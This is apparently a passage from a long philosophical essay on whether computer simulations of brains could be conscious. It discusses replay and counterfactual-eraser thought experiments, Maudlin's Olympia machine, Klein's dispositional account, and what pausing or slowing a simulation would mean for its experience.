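In *Can only meat machines be conscious?* (2025), the philosopher Ned Block, who devised the nation of China thought experiment, distinguishes the role something plays in a computation from the mechanism that performs it. In the two-unit circuit, B's role is to turn A on at the next step, and the mechanism might be a voltage, a valve or a flag. Block argues that computational functionalists have neglected the possibility that consciousness also requires particular biological mechanisms.

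On this view, a more detailed simulation would still lack what consciousness requires. Simulating every ion channel in the brain would add many more roles to the program, but voltages in a computer would still fill all of them. Functionalists will respond with the neuron-replacement thought experiment, in which the mechanisms change but their roles stay the same.

Block's view may fit our intuitions about animals better. If mechanisms matter, a simple animal may be a better candidate for consciousness than a sophisticated AI system, because its nerve cells work much as ours do, whereas the AI system may be the better candidate if roles are what matter. But mechanisms can't be the whole explanation even in humans, and the way nerve cells are organised must matter too. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has about four times as many neurons as the cortex, yet damage to it has little effect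 on consciousness.

Godfrey-Smith has emphasised two features of brains. One is metabolism, which takes place among molecules constantly jostling one another in water. The other is large-scale electrical patterns, such as slow rhythms that extend over millions of cells. He argues that these patterns affect how cells behave, so neurons do more than send one another separate signals. A computer can store numbers that describe a rhythm without the rhythm occurring in the machine. A finer simulation would add more numbers without producing the physical pattern.

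A functionalist can treat these electrical patterns as Chalmers would treat hormones, and count their effects on neurons as part of the organisation that a good simulation must reproduce. Godfrey-Smith could reply that an electrical pattern might be part of a headache itself, not just a cause of someone's complaints about it. If so, an engineer might give a machine these patterns by building hardware whose parts influence one another through real fields, but a machine with a real metabolism would have to be close to a living thing.

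*Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, describes a version of biological naturalism on which computers can't function or behave in sufficiently sophisticated ways because they lack something, such as a metabolism. A brain emulation that functioned as well as a person would be strong evidence against this version, but not against a version on which a machine could do everything a person does and still feel nothing.

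## Whether a brain that is only described or replayed could be conscious

Hardly anyone believes that a stored wiring diagram of a brain has experiences. It is harder to know whether a brain would be conscious if its states all occurred in the right order but no longer caused one another. A running simulation contains a record of the brain, but it also changes the recorded state, its parts affect one another, and it would respond to other inputs if it received them. Philosophers and neuroscientists have devised thought experiments that remove some of these features.

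### Einstein's brain in a book

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published the dialogue "A Conversation with Einstein's Brain" in *The Mind's I* (1981), an anthology he compiled with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The dialogue describes an imaginary book with one page for each neuron in Einstein's brain. Each page has numbers for how readily the neuron fires and which other pages it affects. To ask Einstein a question, a reader works out which of his hearing neurons the sound would have stimulated, follows the effects from page to page, and translates the firing of the neurons that control his speech back into words. With 86 billion neurons, the book would fill 86 million volumes of a thousand pages each. Reading every page once, at one second per page, would take about 2,700 years.

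The closed book is like the printed table for the two-unit circuit. Someone could use it to work out Einstein's reply to any question, but no page affects any other. The book is therefore unlikely to have experiences, unless Moravec and the novelist Greg Egan are right that a simulation needn't run in order, or even run at all. *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?* also explores this idea.

A reader who follows the rules and writes in the new numbers makes the changes that the book can't make by itself. The pages then affect one another, but only through the reader, like the notebook entries in Chalmers's argument. A functionalist who thinks the notebook could support experience should think the book could too, while someone is using it this way. Searle could repeat his Chinese room argument with a reader who holds a conversation with Einstein in German without knowing the language,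 and a functionalist could answer with the systems reply.

Hofstadter later told Tal Cohen that wherever a person's pattern exists in fine enough detail, it is that person's soul and not a "mere simulation" of it. He also thought there was no sharp line between simulations and the real thing. Whether this view makes the closed book Einstein depends on what it takes for a pattern to exist. The closed book is already Einstein if writing the pattern down is enough, but if the pattern consists of events that cause one another, it exists only while somebody is using the book.

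Suppose that after a conversation ends, we print every number the reader wrote down during it. *The hard problem and the measurement problem* (2020) describes a similar case, in which the marks of a finished computation lie in rows in the sand and a mechanical reading head passes over them. The head detects each mark and its gears turn, but it doesn't move any sand, and even its own successive settings are already recorded in the rows. According to the paper, these clicking wooden parts are unlikely to produce consciousness, because they affect nothing.

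Someone reading the printed log might do more than copy it, however. Copying (0,1) after (1,0) requires no knowledge of the two-unit circuit. But a careful reader might look up (1,0) in the circuit's table, find that the next state is (0,1), and only then compare it with the log. This reader has carried out the computation again. If checking a log of Einstein's brain in this way produced any experience, it would come from the new calculation, and the log would only be used to check the results.

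### Replaying a brain's activity in its own neurons

A log can also control a machine or a brain. Gidon, Aru and Larkum, in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (2022), imagine playing a recording of a brain's activity back into the same living neurons. They adapted the idea from Arnold Zuboff's "The Story of a Brain", another piece in *The Mind's I*. The replay keeps the brain's material but removes the causal links between its parts, which is the reverse of what the surgeon does in the neuron-replacement argument.

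Gidon and colleagues imagine showing a woman a green light and asking her to press a button when she consciously sees it, while recording every action potential (the electrical spike a neuron fires) in her brain. Nobody can record every neuron in a human brain yet. The largest electrode array that Gidon and colleagues could cite had 65,536 channels. But in a real experiment, researchers replayed a recorded spike at a single giant synapse in a squid, and the receiving cell responded almost exactly as it did to the original. The thought experiment then continues in three stages.

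1. The experimenters attach a voltage clamp, a device that holds a cell's voltage at a chosen value, to each neuron. The clamps make all the neurons repeat their recorded activity and override every other influence on them. If one neuron made another fire during the recording, the controller now makes both of them fire. The woman presses the button again, because the neurons that control her hand are firing as before.
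2. The experimenters shine a light that blocks specially modified receptors at all the synapses in her brain. No neuron there can make another fire, but the clamps keep them all firing on schedule. The connections to her spinal cord still work, so she still presses the button.
3. Surgeons cut her visual cortex free without damaging it and then take it out of her head. The replay continues in both pieces. More cuts could eventually leave single neurons scattered over any distance, each firing at the right moment.

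If neural firing alone causes experience, the woman sees green throughout, even when her neurons are far apart. Someone who thinks she stops seeing green at the first stage must say what matters besides the firing. Someone who thinks she stops at the second must explain why blocking the synapses matters, since they had already stopped influencing the firing. Perhaps the chemistry at the synapse is part of the experience. If she still sees green after the cut but not after the surgeons move the tissue, then distance matters, and we might wonder whether people with larger brains have different experiences.

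Gidon and colleagues expect readers to find a scattered brain absurd. Blackmon (2010), in *Minds and Material Composition*, points out that according to physics an ordinary brain is also a scattered object, because its molecules have gaps between them. Distance alone therefore seems a weak reason to deny that the scattered neurons are conscious. But the molecules in an ordinary brain act on one another across the gaps, whereas the scattered neurons don't, because at the first stage, before anyone cut anything, they had already stopped making one another fire.

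The table shows what Gidon and colleagues think several theories imply, unless their supporters add further assumptions.

| What consciousness depends on | Replay | Synapses blocked | Visual cortex removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing of particular neurons (Crick and Koch) | She sees green | She sees green | She sees green |
| Feedback between areas of the cortex (Lamme) | She sees green | She sees green | She sees green |
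| Broadcasting information across the brain (global workspace theory) | She may see green | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
| The brain's representation of its own states (higher-order theories) | She may see green | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
| The brain's electromagnetic field | She sees green | She sees green | Her experience may change |
| The brain's causal powers (Searle) | Depends on which powers matter | Depends on which powers matter | Depends on which powers matter |
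| Integrated causal structure (IIT) | She is unconscious | She is unconscious | She is unconscious |

Some of these verdicts seem too quick. If every radio in a city played its own recording of a programme at the usual time, the radio station wouldn't be broadcasting to them. Similarly, the neurons in the replay fire as they would if the brain were broadcasting information, but none receives it from another. A supporter of global workspace theory can therefore say that the woman stops seeing green at the first stage. Gidon and colleagues suspect that such an answer would be ad hoc, but broadcasting and feedback are causal relations by definition, so supporters of these theories needn't add much to their theories to give it.

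Searle's view is harder to apply because he didn't say which causal powers matter. If the relevant one is how a spike travels along a nerve fibre, the replay preserves it. His favourite comparison, that a simulated stomach can't digest a pizza, also seems to support a conscious replay. Gidon and colleagues point out that a real stomach could digest a pizza if we replayed its muscle contractions and enzyme release, and that a heart would pump blood if we replayed the activity of its cells. They ask why the brain should be different.

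A functionalist can answer that pumping is something the heart does to blood, so it doesn't matter what makes the muscle contract. But whether a device adds depends on how it produces the answer. If we force a calculator to display 4 after someone types 2 + 2, it displays the right answer but hasn't added anything. The replay preserves experience if experience is like pumping, and probably destroys it if experience is like adding.

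The question could matter in practice. If scientists replayed the brain activity of an animal in agony, some theories imply that the animal would suffer again, and others that it would feel no more than under a general anaesthetic. Gidon and colleagues also mention visual prostheses, electrodes in the visual cortex that can already make blind people see shapes and colours. If experience depends on neurons affecting one another, controlling more and more of them with electrodes should at some point make the patient see less. But if the electrodes reproduced all the signals that the visual cortex normally sends out, the rest of the brain would react as usual and the patient would report seeing perfectly well. The experiment would then have the same problem as Chalmers's switch between neurons and silicon.

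### The counterfactual eraser

In the first version of the replay, the clamps drive every neuron, so one could say that the woman loses consciousness because the clamps interfere with her brain. *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), by the same three researchers, describes a replay that doesn't interfere with the brain.

The researchers simulated a visual cortex of five neurons on a computer. Each neuron receives signals from three of the others, and two of them also receive input from the eyes, each through its own node. Green light turns on both nodes, and then all five neurons fire. Red or blue light turns on at most one node, and only one neuron fires. The researchers use the network to stand in for whichever computation a functionalist believes is enough for an experience, without claiming that five simulated neurons can see green.

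They recorded the network's response to green light and replayed it with simulated voltage clamps. Each clamp compares a neuron's voltage with the recorded value and injects current only to correct a difference. With no light, the clamps supplied exactly the currents that the eyes would have caused. With red light, they made up for the one missing input, and all five neurons fired as they had for green. With green light, they injected no current because the neurons' voltages already matched the recording.

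We can attach a similar monitor to the two-unit circuit. It holds a log of the undisturbed run and corrects a unit only if the unit is about to differ from the log. The player from the earlier example sets both cells to each log entry in turn.

| System | States without input | States with input at the first step | What turns A on at the second step without input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | (1,0), (0,1), (1,0) | (1,0), (1,1), (1,1) | B |
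| Player | (1,0), (0,1), (1,0) | (1,0), (0,1), (1,0) | The log |
| Circuit with monitor | (1,0), (0,1), (1,0) | (1,0), (0,1), (1,0) | B |

The player doesn't respond to a new input, because its log contains only what happened without one. The monitored circuit doesn't respond either, because the monitor turns A off again. But when there is no input, the monitor does nothing, and B turns A on just as it would without the monitor.

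The researchers call such a monitor a "counterfactual eraser". Suppose a woman with one attached to her brain is looking at a green light. If her experience depends on a computation, and that computation includes how her brain would have responded to red, then switching on the monitor changes the computation. Her experience should therefore change or disappear, even though the monitor does nothing to her neurons. The researchers take this as a reason to doubt that computation produces consciousness.

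The monitor would stop her cortex from responding to red even if the signal reached it. Ordinary limits on what she can see, such as glasses that turn all light green, would also keep her from seeing red, but her cortex would still respond to any red signal that reached it.

According to the paper, IIT has the same strange consequence because the monitor greatly reduces the network's integrated information. IIT's supporters can accept this more easily, since they already think that what silent neurons could do matters to consciousness. But they would still have to accept that an idle machine has taken away most or all of the experience of a woman who is looking happily at a green light.

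The paper compares the monitor to a device that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined in 1969. Someone has secretly put the device in Jones's brain to make him commit a wrong act if he decides against it. Jones doesn't change his mind, so the device stays idle, and Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible for what he does. Most people would probably think, similarly, that the woman goes on seeing green. A functionalist can agree only if the idle monitor doesn't stop her brain from carrying out the computation.

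### Maudlin's machine

Tim Maudlin had found a related problem in "Computation and Consciousness" (1989). He started with something like a replay and added alternatives to it, whereas the eraser removes alternatives from a working computation.

Tim Maudlin assumed that some program produces an experience when a computer runs it on a certain input. He then designed a much simpler machine, Olympia, to reproduce that one run with water. An arm moves along a row of troughs and fills or empties them in the order the run requires. A full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. To reproduce the undisturbed run of the two-unit circuit, an arm would start with trough A full and trough B empty, then empty A and fill B, then fill A and empty B. It wouldn't need to respond to an input, because that run had none.

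Olympia alone doesn't carry out the program, because it would do the wrong thing if the input were different. Maudlin therefore connected spare copies of the original computer to it, one for each step. If anything differs from the original run, the arm stops and a spare takes over. In our example, input at the first step would start a copy of the two-unit circuit, which would go to (1,1). With the spares connected, Olympia would respond correctly to every input. But in the actual run there is no input, so the spares never move. Jamming them all and then freeing them wouldn't change the flow of water.

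This causes trouble for a functionalist who accepts all of the following claims.

1. If two systems go through exactly the same physical activity, they have the same experiences during it.
2. Olympia goes through the same activity whether the spares work or not.
3. A system carries out the program only if it would respond correctly to other inputs.
4. A system has the experience if it carries out the program, and a machine like Olympia with jammed spares doesn't have it.

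The first two claims imply that jamming the spares makes no difference to Olympia's experience. The last two imply that Olympia has the experience when the spares work and lacks it when they are jammed. So at least one claim must be false. One could reject the first and accept that an idle machine in the next room can affect an experience. One could reject the third, but would then need another way to exclude recordings and Putnam's rock. Or one could give up the idea that carrying out a program is enough for consciousness, as Maudlin's argument suggests.

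The spares also may not be enough to make Olympia carry out the program. Chalmers's conditions on implementation might exclude Olympia, especially if every transition of the same type has to use the same mechanism. Kanai and Ma don't count idle machinery. By their standard, a plain replay fails because it has too few counterfactuals, and Olympia fails because its counterfactuals depend on the spares. Their standard seems right about Olympia, but it needs an account of how a working part can have the right counterfactuals without help from idle ones.

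### Klein's dispositional reply

Campero and colleagues explain that the philosopher Colin Klein traces the problem to a mismatch between computation, which depends on what could have happened, and consciousness, which presumably depends on what does happen. Klein adds that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking mechanisms that would otherwise have been active. This fits the idea that experience needs actual activity, but it isn't decisive, because an anaesthetic changes both what neurons do and how they would respond.

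Klein's 2008 solution is to define computation by the dispositions of a system's active parts. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, as a glass tends to break when dropped. The glass is fragile because of its own structure, so it stays fragile in a padded box, even though dropping the box wouldn't break it. According to Klein, a system is computing when its parts have the right dispositions and are exercising them. It doesn't need extra machinery for inputs that never arrive, so it can carry out a program for some inputs but not for others.

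This account handles Olympia well. The water in trough B has no tendency to fill trough A, because the arm does all the filling. The spares have the right dispositions but don't exercise them during the run. Olympia therefore isn't carrying out the program, whether or not the spares work, and a functionalist can still claim that the same activity always produces the same experience. Putnam's rock doesn't carry out the program either, because it lacks parts with the right dispositions.

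The reply also gives a sensible answer about the eraser. In the monitored circuit, B still tends to turn A on, and does so at the second step. The monitor is like the padded box, so the circuit still computes, and the woman with the monitor on her brain can still see green. Gidon and his co-authors suggest that consciousness may depend on "natural" counterfactuals, which the brain's own composition and structure determine and no monitor can erase. A functionalist could say almost the same about the dispositions of a computer's working parts.

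During the full replay, by contrast, the woman's neurons still tend to respond to one another until the experimenters block the synapses, but the clamps prevent them from doing so. A functionalist who follows Klein should therefore say that she stops seeing green at the first stage. This doesn't conflict with the claim about identical activity, because the clamps inject currents that weren't there during the recording.

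Gidon and his co-authors would object that the monitor has become part of the computation, since the monitored network responds to red light as if it were green. Whether they are right depends on where we draw the system's boundary. With a clamp on a living brain, it is natural to treat the monitor as outside the system. In a simulation, the monitor might be a line of code that compares each new state with the log and replaces the state if the two differ. An engineer could mix this line with the rest of the code so thoroughly that the comparison with a padded box would no longer help much.

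Klein's reply is weaker for parts that matter by staying inactive. When the two-unit circuit goes from (1,0) to (0,1), A turns off because neither B nor the input is on. In an electronic circuit, we can say that B is still exercising a disposition, since its low voltage helps keep the next voltage low. But a neuron that stays silent may do almost nothing to its neighbours. While the woman looks at the green light, many neurons that would have fired for red are silent, and it isn't clear whether her experience depends on them. If they count as part of the computation, Klein needs a reason not to count Maudlin's spares. If they don't, an engineer could remove them without affecting what she sees, as long as the other neurons kept firing and affecting one another as before.

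## What a pause does to the experience of a running simulation

Klein's account implies that a paused brain simulation isn't computing. When the two-unit circuit stops at (0,1), B would still turn A on if the clock restarted, but B isn't exercising that disposition while paused. A simulated woman might therefore seem to lose consciousness whenever an operator paused her program. But she couldn't notice this, and some writers have concluded that pauses make no difference to her, or even that her program doesn't need to run at all.

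Suppose the simulated brain is conscious while the program runs. Searle would deny this, as would supporters of integrated information theory if the machine is an ordinary computer, so on their views a pause would not interrupt any experience.

### Why she would not notice a pause

Let *s*ₜ be the state of the simulated brain after *t* steps, *i*ₜ the input at that step, and *F* the program's rule. Then

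*s*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*s*ₜ, *i*ₜ)

During a pause the machine keeps *s*ₜ and doesn't apply *F*. When it resumes, *F* starts from the same state as it would have without the pause. If the inputs from then on are also the same, so is every later state. What the woman remembers and says depends on these states, so she will give the same reports whether the pause lasted a second or a century.

The table shows the two-unit circuit running without input at one step per minute. In the last column, an operator pauses it from 12:01 to 12:02.

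| Time | Without a pause | With a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | (1,0) | (1,0) |
| 12:01 | (0,1) | (0,1) |
| 12:02 | (1,0) | (0,1) |
| 12:03 | (0,1) | (1,0) |
| 12:04 | (1,0) | (0,1) |

If we cross out the repeated (0,1), both columns contain the same sequence of states, but the paused circuit reaches the states after the pause a minute later.

A simulation's state stays fixed during a pause but keeps changing when the simulation runs without input. A running circuit in state (0,1) goes to (1,0) even without input, and a woman sitting in a dark, silent room gets bored because her brain keeps changing. She can't get bored during a pause, because that would require her brain to go through further states.

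The argument also holds only if every part of the simulation stops at the same time. If an engineer freezes only B while the circuit is at (1,0), A turns off at the next step and B stays off, leaving the circuit at (0,0), from which it never recovers without input. Likewise, if half of the simulated brain stopped for a second while the other half kept running, signals would arrive late, and the woman might well notice something wrong.

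After a complete pause, the simulated person could find out that she had been paused by looking at a calendar outside the simulation. But she would be inferring the gap from evidence, like someone who wakes from a dreamless sleep and sees that it is noon.

### What the missing trace leaves open

The argument establishes that the pause leaves no trace in the simulated person's later states, but not that she experienced nothing during it. Some sedatives stop a patient from forming memories but leave her awake enough to answer questions. Afterwards she says she remembers nothing, and we know she was awake only because other people heard her answers. A paused simulation gives no answers, so nobody inside or outside it has that kind of evidence about the pause.

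When the program pauses, the woman's experience may stop, or her last moment of experience may continue for as long as the machine holds the state. Even if it continued, she wouldn't feel that she was waiting, because that feeling would be a different experience and would need a different state. Her reports would be the same in either case.

A functionalist might try to decide between them by pointing out that duration plays no part in the theory. Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, gives examples of the rules that make up a functional organisation, and none of them specifies how long a change of state takes. If experience depends only on such rules, a pause can't affect it, because all of them remain true.

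But a functionalist could just as well add durations to the rules, for example by requiring a part to reach its next state within ten milliseconds. A long pause would then break the rule. Leaving durations out of a description doesn't show that they don't matter. A description of the brain's organisation also leaves out its temperature, yet brains stop working if they get too hot.

Even if durations make no difference to what the woman experiences, they may affect when she experiences it. An operator who pauses the program while she has a headache might want to know whether anyone is suffering during the pause. The operator can't tell from the sequence of states, which is compatible with either answer.

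### From a slow run to no run

Moravec (1998), in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, draws a much more radical conclusion from the fact that nothing inside a simulation reveals how it runs. He points out that the relationships within a simulated world stay the same whether the program runs quickly, slowly or intermittently, and whether its numbers are stored as charges on chips or marks on a tape. An operator could even stop the simulation and translate its program and data for a completely different machine. If the new machine took its steps in a scrambled order, only people outside the simulation would notice.

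Scrambling can mean two different things here. Ye's chip updates the simulated fly's neurons in batches, and the order of the batches within a step doesn't matter as long as each one uses the old values. Scrambling whole states is another matter, since a program normally needs the earlier state to work out the later one. For the two-unit circuit there happens to be a shortcut. Applying its rules twice gives

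A″ = second input OR A

B″ = first input OR B

Without input, the circuit therefore returns to the same state every two steps. A computer can use this to calculate the third state, (1,0), directly from the first, and then calculate the second, (0,1). If we put the results in order afterwards, they look just like an ordinary run. But B, which is on in the second state, did nothing to turn A on in the third, because the computer had already calculated the third state. Changing B in the second state would not change the third.

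A bigger simulation may have no such shortcut. Someone would then have to calculate the whole sequence in the normal order before producing the states again in a scrambled order. If the woman had any experience, she presumably had it during the first calculation, and the scrambled version would be a replay. Anyone who thinks experience requires causal links between successive states can therefore accept pauses and still reject this kind of scrambling.

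In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a man experiments on a simulated copy of himself. The copy counts to ten while computers calculate his states at longer and longer intervals, then out of order, and then in different parts of the world. Each time, the counting seems normal to him. He comes to believe that no computer needs to produce his states, since events scattered across the universe already include some that match his next moment. On this view, he would continue to exist after the machine shut down.

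Spreading the steps over several computers preserves the causal links if each computer receives its starting state from the one before. The specks of dust don't pass states to one another. They match the copy's states only in the sense that someone could list them in a suitable order, as with Putnam's rock.

Moravec gets to a similar place by argument, in roughly these steps.

1. A process simulates a world if some method of decoding turns its states into views of that world.
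2. A decoding that is impractical today may be practical tomorrow, so we should accept every decoding that is mathematically possible.
3. One possible decoding is an enormous table that lists a view for each state of the process.
4. For any process, some such table gives any sequence of views we like. A ticking clock therefore simulates a whole world, if we have a book with an entry for every tick.
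5. A reader can go through the book at any pace, so "even the clock is superfluous".

Moravec concludes that minds exist in the way Plato thought numbers do, as abstract relationships, whether or not anything represents them. Computers, books and brains only provide ways of looking at them. On this view, pausing the simulation would have no effect on the simulated woman, and neither would deleting her program or never writing it.

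A functionalist who requires causal links can reject the second step. Moravec defends that step by saying that there is no obvious cutoff between practical and impractical decodings, and he compares people who draw one to people who dismiss a foreign language as gibberish. But a foreign sentence has meaning because of how its speakers use it, and writing a dictionary for the sound of rain wouldn't give the sound a meaning.

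For a functionalist, whether a system runs a brain simulation depends on whether its states produce one another as the brain's do, however hard they are to decode. An encrypted simulation might be impossible for us to read, but it still meets this condition. A clock with a book that translates its readings into brain states is easy to read, but whoever wrote the book did all the computing. Chalmers's conditions exclude the clock for this reason. A simulation can therefore survive any number of pauses, but it still needs its hardware to do the computing.

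Moravec expects the objection that we can interfere with a running simulation but not with a finished script. He replies that a script can include alternatives, as some old textbooks did by sending the reader to one page after a right answer and to another after a wrong one. Mathematically, he says, even a human being is a compact encoding of a script with responses to every possible history of inputs. This reply works against anyone who cares only about getting the right responses, but not against Kanai and Ma, who exclude a machine that stores every response because it has no lasting parts that affect one another.

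Moravec also accepts a strange moral consequence of his view. If the suffering of simulated people exists in the abstract anyway, someone who runs a simulation full of people in agony isn't necessarily more wicked than a novelist whose characters are unhappy. He thinks the danger is that the simulation could harm its viewers, or that tortured minds could escape into the outside world. Most people would probably rather reject the second step of his argument than accept this consequence.

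A related problem arises if a simulation's states all occur at once instead of being separated by pauses. In *timeless flow of consciousness*, Pruss (2020) imagines a computer made of perfectly rigid and perfectly meshed gears. Turning one gear turns all the others at the same instant, so a single turn of the crank could do all the computing for a lifetime. Each state would still explain the next, but none would come before another in time. Pruss infers that either computational theories of mind are false or the felt flow of consciousness requires no real time.

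Nobody could build this machine, because real gears bend slightly and a push travels through steel at about five kilometres per second. Unlike an ordinary computer, it would also need separate gears for every step, much like the unfolded copy of the two-unit circuit, because it goes through all its states simultaneously and one gear can't be in two positions at once. A functionalist who requires the same parts to last from one step to the next can say that the gears never implement the right computation, and then neither of Pruss's alternatives follows.

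### A thousand-year pause in the middle of a tune

Campero and colleagues quote two questions from a draft by the philosopher Derek Shiller. If someone pauses a computation for 1,000 years midway through an experience, does the experience stretch over all that time, or does the subject feel nothing? And if a computer's clock ticks only once every thousand years, and the machine does nothing between ticks, do its experiences come and go?

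Someone can be midway through an experience only if the experience takes time. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) cites the psychologist William James, who compared the present to a saddle-back on which we sit and look both ways in time, rather than to a knife-edge. When the woman hears the second note of a tune, she seems to hear it as following the first. Philosophers call the short stretch of time that we seem to experience as a whole the "specious present", and they disagree about how it arises.

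On one account, a brief state contains everything in a moment of experience. The philosopher Edmund Husserl thought each such moment includes an impression of what is happening now, a retention of what has just happened and an anticipation of what is about to happen. The two-unit circuit has a very simple counterpart to retention. Since B always takes A's previous value, the state (0,1) shows that A is off now and was on one step ago. Similarly, the simulated brain's state at the second note would include any effects that remained from the first.

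If the machine stops there, the state remains complete, so the pause can't come between the two notes. But it's unclear from the account whether the woman goes on hearing them during the pause. If holding the state is enough for experience, she hears them for a thousand years, although it seems to her like an instant. If experience requires activity, she hears nothing until the machine restarts.

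The second answer is easier to defend. If holding the state were enough for experience, it would be hard to explain why the same state stored on a disk or printed in a book wouldn't also be enough. The paused machine differs in that its wiring is ready to run, but the wiring does nothing during the pause. A functionalist who thinks that the closed book about Einstein has no experiences has much the same reason to think that the stopped machine has none.

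On the other account, the experience itself extends through time. The woman's experience of the two notes begins with the first note and ends with the second, and no single state contains it. The operator can therefore stop the machine halfway through the experience.

One version of this account requires the two halves to be next to each other in physical time. The pause would then break up the experience. The woman would hear one note and, a thousand years later, another, but she would never hear the second as following the first. She would still say that she had heard a tune, because her later states would be the same as without the pause. Like Joe in Chalmers's story about fading qualia, she would be rational but wrong about her own experience.

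This version also has trouble with ordinary runs, because a digital simulation has small gaps between its steps even when nobody pauses it. If every gap broke up an experience, the simulated woman would never hear a tune. If only long gaps do, there must be a length at which they start to, even though crossing it would change nothing she said. The characteristic speeds of processes in a living brain could provide a limit that isn't arbitrary, but it isn't clear why that limit should apply to simulated processes, which slow down and stop along with everything else in the program.

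A less strict version requires only that the first half lead to the second in the right way. A chess game adjourned overnight is still one game. Likewise, the woman's experience of the tune could be one experience with a thousand-year gap, and she would feel nothing during the gap and not notice it afterward. Pruss mentions the possibility that the time internal to a process is just as real as the time outside it, which would fit this version.

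So most versions of both accounts agree that the woman would hear the tune as usual, and the better ones imply that she feels nothing during the pause. They disagree more about the very slow clock. If each tick advances the simulated brain by a tenth of a millisecond, one second of her life takes ten million years. If experience requires activity and a brief state can contain a whole moment, each tick might bring a complete moment that differs very slightly from the last. If experience requires activity but also extends through time, a single tick is far too short for an experience, and the experience of two notes takes thousands of ticks. Either way, an outsider would call her experience periodic, but she would not. There is a further problem of whether separate steps like these can make up a single moment.

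Shiller describes two thought experiments that involve even more stillness. In the first, a publisher issues an atlas every year that shows the state of every neuron in one brain. The editors make each new edition by deducing from the last one what every neuron will do next. Each edition covers a tenth of a millisecond, so it takes ten thousand years to cover one second. In the second, a wall holds a frozen human brain for every possible brain state, and a computer moves an arrow from one brain to another whose state could come next. The brain state the arrow points to changes only because the arrow moves to a different brain.

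In both cases every state is permanently paused, and the run consists of going from one motionless thing to another. Someone can accept that a simulation is conscious despite pauses without accepting that the atlas and the wall are conscious too if, as Shiller thinks, the parts that play the functional roles need some kind of integrity. Shiller uses the atlas and the wall as problem cases for versions of functionalism that let us divide a system into parts however we like. A paused computer can have this integrity because the memory cells that hold the woman's state before the pause are the ones that the processor updates after it, whereas no frozen brain on the wall ever turns into the next.

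The hardware may run other computations during a pause. The clusters of chips that run chatbots often work on many conversations in turn, pausing each one while they process the others. In *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, Shiller (2025) considers what follows if each computation would produce consciousness when run alone. He finds two coherent options, that many minds could be interwoven in one cluster or that there could be at most one, and sees no clear way to choose between them.

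Suppose a machine alternates between simulating two women, one listening to music and the other suffering from a headache. Neither program affects the other's numbers, so neither woman will report anything unusual. If the parts of an experience belong together because the earlier ones lead to the later ones, the music and the headache don't mix, because no state of one program produces a state of the other. If they belong together because they are close in physical time, it is harder to explain why each moment of music would join the next moment of music and not the headache in between.

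The answers could also matter for the women's welfare. If the headache lasts a minute in the simulation and a year in the laboratory, we need to know which duration determines how bad it is. It seems natural to go by how long it feels to her. Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, agrees that this is intuitive but doubts that we can make sense of felt duration in the way this view requires. Counting simulated seconds doesn't obviously solve the problem, because an hour in a waiting room can feel longer than an hour at a party.

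### When the world does not wait

So far we have assumed that the simulation receives the same inputs at the same steps, with or without the pause. This is realistic if its surroundings are also simulated, or if it receives nothing from outside. If the input comes from the real world, a pause can change what happens afterwards.

If the two-unit circuit receives a pulse between 12:02 and 12:03, the one-minute pause changes every later state. According to the table, the unpaused circuit is at (1,0) when the pulse arrives, so it goes to (1,1) and stays there. The paused circuit is still at (0,1), so it goes to (1,0), as it would have without the pulse, and keeps alternating.

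Some computers have to keep to a schedule like this to do their job. In *Computing in the nick of time*, Ritchie and Klein discuss the version of Pac-Man for the Atari 2600 games console. The console had too little memory to store a whole picture, so the program had to change the picture while the television was drawing it, at one line every 63.6 millionths of a second. A change that came too early or too late ruined the display. The processor was also too slow to draw the round dots that Pac-Man eats in the original, so they are rectangles on the Atari.

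Engineers call this real-time computing and classify its deadlines by what happens if the machine misses one. If it misses a hard deadline, the whole system has failed. If it misses a firm one, the late result is useless, and if it misses a soft one, the result gradually loses its value. Ritchie and Klein argue that in such cases correct timing is part of the task itself. One could object that the program only has to compute an answer and the time it is due. They reply that knowing when an answer is due doesn't explain how the machine reliably gives it on time, and that explaining this requires looking at the hardware.

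Campero and colleagues suggest that the brain is a computer built into a body, with deadlines to meet. If so, a description of the brain's computations is incomplete if it leaves out their timing, and so is the usual picture of a program that could run on anything at any speed. They take this as a reason to adopt a richer notion of computation while keeping the basic idea of functionalism.

Ritchie and Klein discuss how to explain what computers and brains do, and they make no claim about consciousness. Missing a deadline is failing at a task, and people can fail at tasks while fully conscious. Someone who swings too late at a tennis ball still sees it go past. To show that a pause destroys experience, one would have to show that experience itself depends on keeping up with the world, but the Atari example is not evidence of that.

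Timing may also matter inside the brain. Two signals that reach a neuron within a few milliseconds of each other may make it fire when neither would alone. A complete pause doesn't disturb this, because both simulated signals stop and then arrive together after the restart. So the timing argument applies mainly to simulations that interact with something outside the program.

Shanahan describes a similar difference between animals and chatbots of the kind available in early 2024. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with a separate calculation for each. An operator can suspend the model between two tokens, between two turns of the conversation or in the middle of a calculation, use the chips for something else for as long as he likes, and then continue without affecting the answer. An animal's brain has to keep pace with its surroundings, because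 a ball that a child was trying to catch would keep falling even if her brain could stop.

Shanahan thinks the fact that a language model can be suspended doesn't imply that its experiences, if it had any, would be isolated flashes. James's image for such flashes was a glow-worm that lights up the point it covers and leaves everything else dark. Each of the model's calculations is affected by the conversation so far and serves to predict what comes next, so both the recent past and the near future have some role in it. This fits the account on which a brief state can contain a moment with some breadth. But Shanahan also suspects that there may be nothing further to discover about how time seems to such a system, even if people come to call it conscious.

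He is less optimistic about a simulated brain than most functionalists would be. If the simulation is accurate, the woman's brain retains the last note and anticipates the next as a living brain does, so functionalists have a specific reason to think the tune sounds the same to her. How a pause affects her dealings with the outside world depends on the operator's setup. If she is controlling a robot that is cooking dinner, the pan may boil over during a pause, whereas a kitchen that is part of the simulation stops when she does.

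## Whether a conscious moment can be computed one step at a time

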